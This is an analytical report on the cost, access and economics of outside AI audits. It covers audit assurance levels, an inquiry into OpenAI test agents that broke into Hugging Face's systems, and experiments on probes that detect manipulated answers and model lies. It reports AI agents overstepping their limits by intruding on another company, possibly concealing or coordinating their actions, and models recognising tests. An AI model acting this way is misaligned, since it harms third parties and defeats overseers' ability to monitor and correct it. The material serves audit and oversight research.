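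| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box use of the main systems; samples of training logs; safety documents and incident records; staff across several departments | Accredited organisations, with subcontractors for fields such as biosafety | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box use of all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Several accredited auditors, whom the audited company does not pay | Several million dollars a year |
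| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Independent teams from different organisations, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and reads what the company provides. This can reveal an obvious gap between policy and practice, but won't catch a company that hides something. AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own evaluations to see whether it reported them honestly, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors would expect to find most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for companies or countries that will cheat if they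 can.

So the more an auditor distrusts the company, the more the audit costs. This is a problem for challengers, who often distrust the company from the start. But the costs on the scale are for confirming a claim, and refuting one can cost far less. Brundage and colleagues also assume that the company cooperates and has a chance to fix problems before the results come out, a chance that a hostile challenger wouldn't offer.

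The two higher levels do not yet exist in practice. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They call the cost figures loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". Some of them work at evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know what the work involves but also stand to gain if more of it is done. The figure for AAL-1 looks reasonable. At $150 an hour, $300,000 pays for 2,000 hours, enough for five people for ten weeks if they get their computing free. The figure for the two higher levels is harder to believe because it is the same for both, even though AAL-4 adds more audit teams, physical inspections and destructive hardware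 testing.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what had happened. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Platformer noted that OpenAI allowed the investigation voluntarily.

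OpenAI and the researchers agreed on July 29 to a two-day visit. After the researchers raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days on August 5 and another two on August 15. The researchers published their 91-page report on August 26, after six days on the premises.

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them only for tests?
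2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test that they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could explain much about the agents, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

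Within those limits, they had unusually good material. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and several times received it.

They could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model under different conditions, which would have been the most direct way to test an explanation of its behaviour.

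OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

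METR also needs good relations with developers, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside evaluators. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that didn't expect to be invited back might write more freely, but developers probably wouldn't give it access.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its policy, but it accepted free API credits. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits over the six days, or roughly $300 for each agent's record. The credits paid for AI agents to read the records and look for patterns. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

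Reading all 1,300 records by hand was impractical because many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each. Reading all of them would take 130,000 hours and cost $19.5 million at METR's rate. The $400,000 was a small fraction of that, but it bought the researchers a less reliable reading.

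### Relying on the developer's model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading, and it was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues raise this serious criticism of their inquiry themselves. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for a while. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

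The researchers also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule this out and are not confident that they would have spotted it.

Their main reply is that they had no other way to do the work in the time available. They write that a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the amount of data made this "completely infeasible". In a post archived by The Code, one team member added that they had no strong reason to expect the AIs to sabotage the investigation, and that understanding such incidents looks likely to get harder.

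This is a fair defence of the researchers but a weaker one of the arrangement, because the deadline and the choice of model both followed from the terms of access. Another company's model could have checked the first model's work, but only if OpenAI had let its confidential records go to a competitor. A model with public weights, running on isolated machines, would have avoided that problem, but METR would have needed its own hardware, which the $400,000 in free credits could not have paid for.

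### The price of a longer inquiry

In October 2026, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. That is 25 times the cost of the Hugging Face inquiry for about ten times the duration, or about two and a half times as much per day.

Wages explain little of the difference. At $150 an hour, paying three people for six eight-hour days comes to less than $22,000. Ten people working for two months would cost about half a million dollars, leaving more than $9 million of METR's estimate for other things, presumably mostly computing. If so, computing is now the main cost of investigating AI agents, even though the August inquiry lacked human judgement most.

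A fuller inquiry would also have to answer harder questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of the most serious incidents to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The August inquiry could study the agents' reasoning, but the role of training was outside its scope. To find a cause in training, researchers may have to retrain a model with something changed and see whether the behaviour disappears, which takes far more computing than reading old records.

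OpenAI's own spending makes the estimate look less extravagant. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used 3 million graphics-processor hours on its investigation by early August. At $1.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face used for its benchmark costs, that time would be worth $4.5 million, or about 11 times the value of the credits the outside team used. High-end processors cost more to rent, so the real value was probably higher.

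For an independent organisation, $10 million is a very large bill, twice what METR (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could use in all of 2026. It also casts doubt on the estimate of several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because investigating one serious incident could cost an auditor at those levels more than the year's budget in two months.

Time may be easier to get than money. After a separate set of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic made an initial eight-week agreement with METR, close to the two months in METR's estimate. The two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

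## Whether data and computing can replace access to the model

METR got its eight weeks with Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to them. A challenger without a developer's agreement can still buy tokens, rent processors and hire experts. Whether these are enough for a sound finding depends on the claim. They help a lot in measuring how a system treats different groups of people, but they do little to expose a developer that doctors the answers its system gives testers.

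### The case against black-box testing

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a tester who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter. Tests that find no problems therefore prove little without further assumptions.

Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and compare them. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't registering the user's politics.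 That result would be better evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of examples.

A tester who sees only outputs also can't distinguish the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it, and may mistake a filter's refusal for the model's. Finding failures is slower too, because a tester with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, while a tester without them has to use trial and error.

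But according to the same paper, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models, where they could see everything, and then found that the same prompts worked on the closed ones. So a challenger with enough computing can sometimes make up for a lack of access by studying a different model.

The argument for access has since become stronger. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access because models can now recognise tests. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that no test of the finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose long before the model was ready for release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but it is hard to see how a customer's queries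 could have revealed what happened inside OpenAI. Holz similarly argues in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the incidents those companies disclosed in 2026.

### Why developers withhold access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from evaluators, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list several in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards. Details of a model's design and training are valuable because better algorithms have roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the company to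 share, and a description of the safeguards could help people get around them.

Companies' other motives for restricting access are harder to defend. According to Bucknall and colleagues, secrecy about training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and vagueness about versions would let it show evaluators a different model from the one it sells. Casper and colleagues note that deeper access could also reveal poor risk management and lead to lawsuits. They quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there "will always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, and call the claim unsubstantiated.

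They also think developers could manage the security risk. Auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could address the remaining risk. Employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

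Black-box access isn't guaranteed either. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, reports that a company can restrict a researcher's account, and that many companies block requests in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* adds that researchers risk legal claims for breach of contract or copyright. Some commenters wanted legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for people who study AI risks in good faith.

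### An experiment on the trade-off

This dispute has mostly been about principles, and few researchers have measured how much access an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far extra data or computing could make up for missing access.

In their experiment, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever an auditor would be able to see and gives a verdict. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer, then score it on new cases. They vary three things:

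- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe sees only the model's final answer. Next it gets the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The layers nearest the output come first.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make, or the number of replies it can study.
- **Computing.** This is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe.

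The researchers trained probes for every combination of access level, number of queries and number of parameters, repeating each 64 times with different random choices. Let *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) be the best score that any probe reached with access *a*, *n* queries and *c* parameters. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same *P*, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can use more queries to make up for shallower access. If it runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries do not improve the score.

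Goyal and colleagues applied this method to three audit tasks.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
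| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Score | Average error of the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer (or lie) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

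### Fairness gaps

If a model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, its fairness gap is 0.15. The researchers trained their classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. They rewarded unequal treatment in some classifiers and penalised it in others, so that the gaps varied widely.

Data and computing mattered more than deeper access to the model. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, going from the fewest queries to the most cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who has the outputs has the information needed to estimate it.

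The benefit of computing comes partly from the study's design. The probe had to learn to subtract one average from another, which a human auditor can do without a neural network. Some probes were also too small to learn much. With 100 queries, each probe received 5,450 numbers, but the smallest had layers only one neuron wide.

Ordinary statistics give a better idea of what such an audit would cost. If an auditor splits *n* queries evenly between two groups and the model accepts about half of each, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is 1/√*n*. That is 10 percentage points for 100 queries and 1 point for 10,000. At the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Astra, 10,000 queries of 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens each would cost about $100. For this kind of claim, a challenger can therefore replace access to the model with a small amount of money.

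### Manipulated answers

This audit works only if the answers are genuine. In the manipulation task, the developer replaces the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different input, as a company might do to hide discrimination. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a substitute input that led to the opposite decision with about the same confidence and was otherwise as close as possible to the real one.

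A probe given only final answers scored about 0.50, however much data or computing it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains traces of which input the model actually processed. These gains raised the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. Larger probes rarely helped, while more queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had deeper access.

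The amount of access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the confidence, the swapped answers had suspiciously low confidence, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the numerical score alone. A more determined developer could also fake the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than faking an answer but did not test it.

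Uninvited challengers who test a model through ordinary customer accounts should get the same answers as other customers, because a developer can only doctor the answers it gives to auditors if it knows who they are. Invited evaluators can't be as sure that they are getting the same answers as customers. Uninvited challengers lose this advantage if the developer notices the pattern of their queries, and it can then also close their accounts.

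### Lies

For the lie task, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from open models. Each model had to answer whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told it either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

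The table gives the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probes.

| What the probe saw | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Without that layer, even 30 times as many replies gave a slightly lower result (0.90 with 3,000 replies, compared with 0.92 with 100 replies and the layer). Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

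These averages hide large differences between models. With 3,000 replies and a small probe, the text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, extra data did make up for the missing layer. A regulator that set a standard level of access after studying Gemma might therefore ask for too little access to Mistral.

Reading the models' internals was also very cheap. Running about 20,800 replies through the four models took 2.4 hours of processor time. That would cost less than $4 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour, though the processors for this job rent for more, so anyone with permission to see the hidden layers can afford to use them.

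The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question or deliberately choosing the wrong option. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. When models deliberately chose wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. On average, more training data made probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

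Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which could leave traces in the hidden layers. If so, the experiment overstates how much internal access would help in real audits, where the most worrying lies are the ones a model tells without being instructed to.

### How far the results carry

All these audits were simulations. The probes for fairness and manipulation learned from more than a thousand similar models whose gaps or tricks the researchers already knew. Someone who suspects a single commercial product would not have this advantage. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are not an upper limit on what an auditor could do.

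The measure of computing is also a poor guide to cost in dollars. The largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, compared with 70 billion in the language model. The finding that larger probes rarely catch more manipulation doesn't tell us about METR's $10 million inquiry, which would use computing for quite different work. The number of queries corresponds more closely to the token bills that challengers pay.

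The access in the experiment extended to the hidden layers but not to weights, fine-tuning, training data or company documents, which may matter more. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

They want audit rules to specify access, data and computing together, according to the audit's purpose. A developer that refuses to reveal its model's hidden layers could offer many free queries instead. This evidence suggests that the queries would be a reasonable substitute in a fairness audit, but a poor one when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating.

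### Keeping the tests private

Every question a tester sends to a commercial model passes through the developer's servers, where the developer could see it. For this reason, testers of OpenAI's o3 used only the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and held back the fully private set. A challenger who relies on many queries may have to keep paying experts to write new questions.

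Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty the mutual privacy problem. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other side. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, the problem exists when

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Developers and evaluators each need something that the other wants to hide. Some of an evaluator's questions, such as those about hacking, may contain dangerous information. Evaluators may also want to hide how they calculate the score, since a developer that knows the formula can build a model to satisfy it. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that most work on secure access had protected developers and neglected evaluators.

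OpenMined had tried sealed-off processing only on small systems, but in August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that previously either evaluators had to hand over their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. The pilot ran the model on the questions inside a protected part of Google's cloud, where the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI ran the first evaluation, using unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own questions.

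This solves a problem, and it also makes it harder for a developer to tailor the model's answers, because the developer can't see the questions. But it protects the test without giving the evaluator any more access to the model. Google also had to agree to it, so a challenger can't use this method if the developer wants to keep them out.

### When there is no agreed measure

Goyal and colleagues' method starts with something to measure and a set of right answers, but some of the most serious claims about AI have neither. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether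 training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra finds the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. If so, even a challenger with full access and unlimited money would not know what result would refute them.

Others had similar concerns. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published the day before Cotra's essay, addressed how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies had promised outside evaluators access. In April, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues had reported on a workshop about systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals (*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, 2026). They concluded that many existing evaluation methods suit such systems poorly and that the field needs a research plan for measurement.

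Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risks, test them in many ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then draw their own conclusions and see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. Challengers with neither money nor access would also benefit, because they could use evidence someone else had paid for. But publishing the evidence conflicts with the need to keep tests private and with developers' redactions. The Hugging Face investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their prompts or code.

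Cotra makes a good case that gaps in the science limit audits of the risk of losing control of AI more than a lack of money does. The lie detectors are a small example, since they seemed almost perfect until the kind of lie changed. The argument is much weaker for claims about a hiring tool's fairness gap or an agent's error rate, which auditors already know how to measure.

The missing research is not always expensive. The main runs of Goyal and colleagues' experiment took about 3,700 hours of GPU time, which costs about $5,500 at $1.50 an hour, less than a single pass through PaperBench. They could study the hidden layers of the four language models because the weights are public, but they would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the work on GPT-6 Astra.

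## Why high costs leave testing to a few organisations

Goyal and colleagues could run their experiment for a few thousand dollars partly because other people had already trained the language models and collected the lies. A tester who has to build everything from scratch spends most of the money before the first run. Economists call this a fixed cost, because it stays the same however many tests follow. The price of each further test is the marginal cost. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost and *n* the number of evaluations, then

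*average cost per evaluation = F/n + c*

In AI testing, *F* includes staff, private tasks, secure computers and the time it takes to win a developer's trust.

### An expensive range and a cheap run

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests). Unlike an earlier range, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

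Using the range costs very little by comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median cost at $168 for 15.4 hours of work, so 12 runs at that price come to about $2,000.

Two earlier contracts give a rough idea of what such ranges cost to build. The British government awarded one worth £999,600 (about $1.3 million) for simulated company networks on which to test AI agents, according to Contracts Finder (2025), its procurement site. The other, for ranges that imitate critical infrastructure, was worth £590,500 (Contracts Finder, 2025). Neither notice mentions Zero Energy, and each contract may have covered several ranges.

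Suppose a private test environment and the people to run it cost $1 million, and each evaluation costs another $2,000. A developer uses the environment 100 times and an outsider uses it twice.

| | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 100 | 2 |
| Fixed cost per evaluation | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Marginal cost per evaluation | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average cost per evaluation | $12,000 | $502,000 |
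| Total spending | $1,200,000 | $1,004,000 |

The outsider spends almost as much as the developer and gets a fiftieth of the results. Cheaper tokens would not help much. If the runs were free, the average cost per result would fall by 17% for the developer and 0.4% for the outsider.

Developers do test this often, because they check a model repeatedly during training. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 intermediate versions of its Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites a finding that testing such versions can cost more than the training. The formula also helps explain why independent audits are cheap for Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose long experience gives them a large *n*.

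Frequent testers lose nearly all of their advantage when someone else has paid the fixed cost. If a public benchmark takes $1,000 to set up and $9,500 to run, the developer pays an average of $9,510 per run and the outsider $10,000. So frequent testers have an advantage mainly in tests that have to stay private.

It also assumes that the environment stays useful. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model succeeds on every run, the range can't show whether the next model is better. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. A $1 million range would cost about $33,000 per model if it stayed useful for 30 models, but about $333,000 per model if it stayed useful for only three.

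Spending less on construction is risky, since even after five months and an expert review, Zero Energy had a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Security is another recurring expense. In October 2026, AISI reported changes to make its tests of dangerous capabilities more secure and said some work remained.

### The developer's price advantage

Developers also pay less for each run. An outsider who tests a commercial model pays the retail price or asks for free credits, while the developer pays only what it costs to operate the model. Developers keep that cost private, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. If operating a model costs half the retail price, repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost a developer about $160,000 and an outsider $320,000.

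The gap narrows when a developer is short of processors. A processor running a test can't serve a paying customer, so the test also costs the developer revenue.

For the same reason, credits usually cost a developer less than their face value. OpenAI could give METR's team $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face inquiry while spending far less than that in cash. Credits can remove an outsider's price disadvantage entirely, but only for outsiders the developer chooses to help.

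### Why each user waits for another to pay

A published test result is what economists call a public good. Any number of people can use it, and the tester can't easily charge them. Suppose 500 businesses want to know whether an agent leaks customers' card numbers. The answer is worth $1,000 to each, and the test costs $55,000. The answer is worth $500,000 to them in total, but no single business gains enough to justify paying for the test, and each would do best if another paid.

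Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly rely on the results its developer reports, partly because this takes no computing. Buyers also have few alternatives. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a model's abilities in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* as a "credence good", something whose quality buyers can't directly assess, so buyers rely on scores instead.

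The developer has a reason to pay for testing because good results help it sell the model, but it has little reason to pay for results that don't affect sales. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave low priority to disclosing matters such as where their data came from and the labour behind content moderation, unless disclosure helped adoption or a rule required it. Leicht similarly argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that businesses will pay for assurance about a narrow range of risks close to their commercial interests, while broader safety evaluations depend on grants and government contracts.

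A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run overlapping tests on the same model, because most published results give only a score, without the records another team could use. Hugging Face describes the field as "paying retail every time". An independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Some of this repetition is useful, because a second team may find the first team's mistakes.

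The public-good problem is therefore worst for new tests and neglected subjects. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a shared collection to which 30 organisations contributed. In June 2026 it held 101,955 reported results on 5,816 models, but it over-represented English-language benchmarks and very large models.

### A few powerful customers

An evaluator that works with unreleased models has very few potential customers. If it has five clients of equal size, losing one costs it 20% of its income, whereas an accountant with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2%. Even evaluators that refuse payment, such as METR, need the developer's permission to test its next model.

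An auditor that depends on a client for a large income has a strong motive to keep that client happy. A well-known example from financial auditing is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

Developers can also reward evaluators without paying them. Leicht points out that developers decide who gets access and which results to feature in the reports they publish with their models. He thinks they have used frightening results about what a model can do to their advantage, because such results also make the model look powerful.

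But having few competitors also gives evaluators some bargaining power. A developer that wants a respected outsider to vouch for its model has few to choose from, and would attract suspicion if it dropped METR after a harsh report. It is hard to judge how much this protects evaluators, because most of their contracts are confidential.

### When a challenge is worth the cost

Challengers who pay their own way have a simpler calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a test produces a finding strong enough to persuade others, *V* the value of that finding to the challenger, and *C* the full cost. The test is worth running only if

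*p × V > C*

Suppose a journalist would pay up to $10,000 for a good story about a faulty AI product. A test that can expose an error rate of 5% when the company promised 2% costs less than $400, so it is worth running if the chance of getting the story is above 4%.

The cost of testing the leaking agent is harder to justify. Suppose the journalist suspects that the agent leaks once in 1,000 runs, ten times the developer's limit. If that is right, the $5,500 test has an 80% chance of exposing it. The journalist would have to be about 69% sure beforehand to justify the expense. No degree of suspicion would justify the $55,000 test needed to confirm the developer's claim.

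The journalist could start with a small trial of 300 runs, for about $550. This gives a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak if the suspicion is right, but only a 3% chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, so a leak would be a good reason to pay for more runs.

Legal risk can outweigh all of this. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors typically have far less capital than developers, and may sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Even a 1% chance of losing $1 million adds $10,000 to the expected cost, as much as the journalist's story is worth.

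The rule predicts which claims outsiders will leave untested. Claims about rare failures cost too much to check. Claims that are probably true are unlikely to produce a finding, although the public would benefit from having them confirmed. Small harms to many people may add up to a serious problem without giving anyone enough reason to pay for a test. According to Leicht, a report that a model misbehaves 1% of the time makes nearly as good a headline as a report that it misbehaves half the time. An evaluator who depends on publicity therefore has little reason to pay for the extra runs that would distinguish the two.

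When few organisations can afford to test AI systems, the absence of criticism is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer's claim has a 50% chance of being false, and any outsider who tests a false claim will expose it. If outsiders test 90% of such claims and nobody has published a refutation of this one, the chance that it is false drops to 9%. If they test only 10%, the chance is still 47%, so the lack of a refutation is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

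### Who has to prove the claim

In these examples, a claim stands until somebody refutes it. A law or a buyer can reverse this by requiring the developer to support the claim before it is accepted.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer would change the result for the leaking agent. If the journalist has to prove the leak, the test probably doesn't happen and the false claim stands. The developer would instead have to show 30,000 runs without a leak, and an agent that leaks once in 1,000 runs would leak about 30 times and fail. This test costs ten times as much as the journalist's, but the company that profits from the claim would pay for it.

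Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after a product called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide tragedy later led the country to require evidence that drugs work.

A burden of proof can be too strict. Some products that meet the claim would still fail the test by chance, and some useful products would never earn enough to pay for the proof. The burden also has to apply to a specific claim, and a stricter rule might encourage companies to make their safety claims even vaguer.

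Recent law moves part of the burden to developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites SB 315, an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to get an independent third-party audit every year. The developer still hires the auditor, who checks compliance with the law's requirements, including publishing a safety framework. This is a much narrower task than proving every claim about a product.

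### How few evaluators there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. When evaluators set up a forum to agree on standards in December 2025, all eight founding members were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

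The field has probably grown since then, but developers' reports are a poor guide to its size because they don't always name the outside evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party testing without naming the testers. A count of named evaluators would therefore be too low.

The figures on academic computing are older and less direct. Hugging Face cites a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that industry's AI models in 2021 were 29 times larger than academic ones. This gap reflects who could afford to train large models, but testers don't need their own processors to test a model through a developer's API. The gap matters more for tests that involve training. For example, a team has to train a new model design 80 times to evaluate it on The Well, a collection of scientific datasets.

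Even without such hardware, the cost of a publishable comparison can exceed a university budget. Hugging Face calculates that running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally have a fraction of developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools.

But some kinds of testing are not concentrated in a few organisations. Reuel and colleagues examined 248 sources that reported on the social impacts of AI models after their release, and third parties alone produced 211 of them. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. The study counts sources, not organisations, and leaves out the dangerous-capability tests in which AISI, METR and Apollo specialise. It still shows that outsiders produce plenty of evidence when a test is fairly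 cheap and needs no special permission.

### Cost, access or talent

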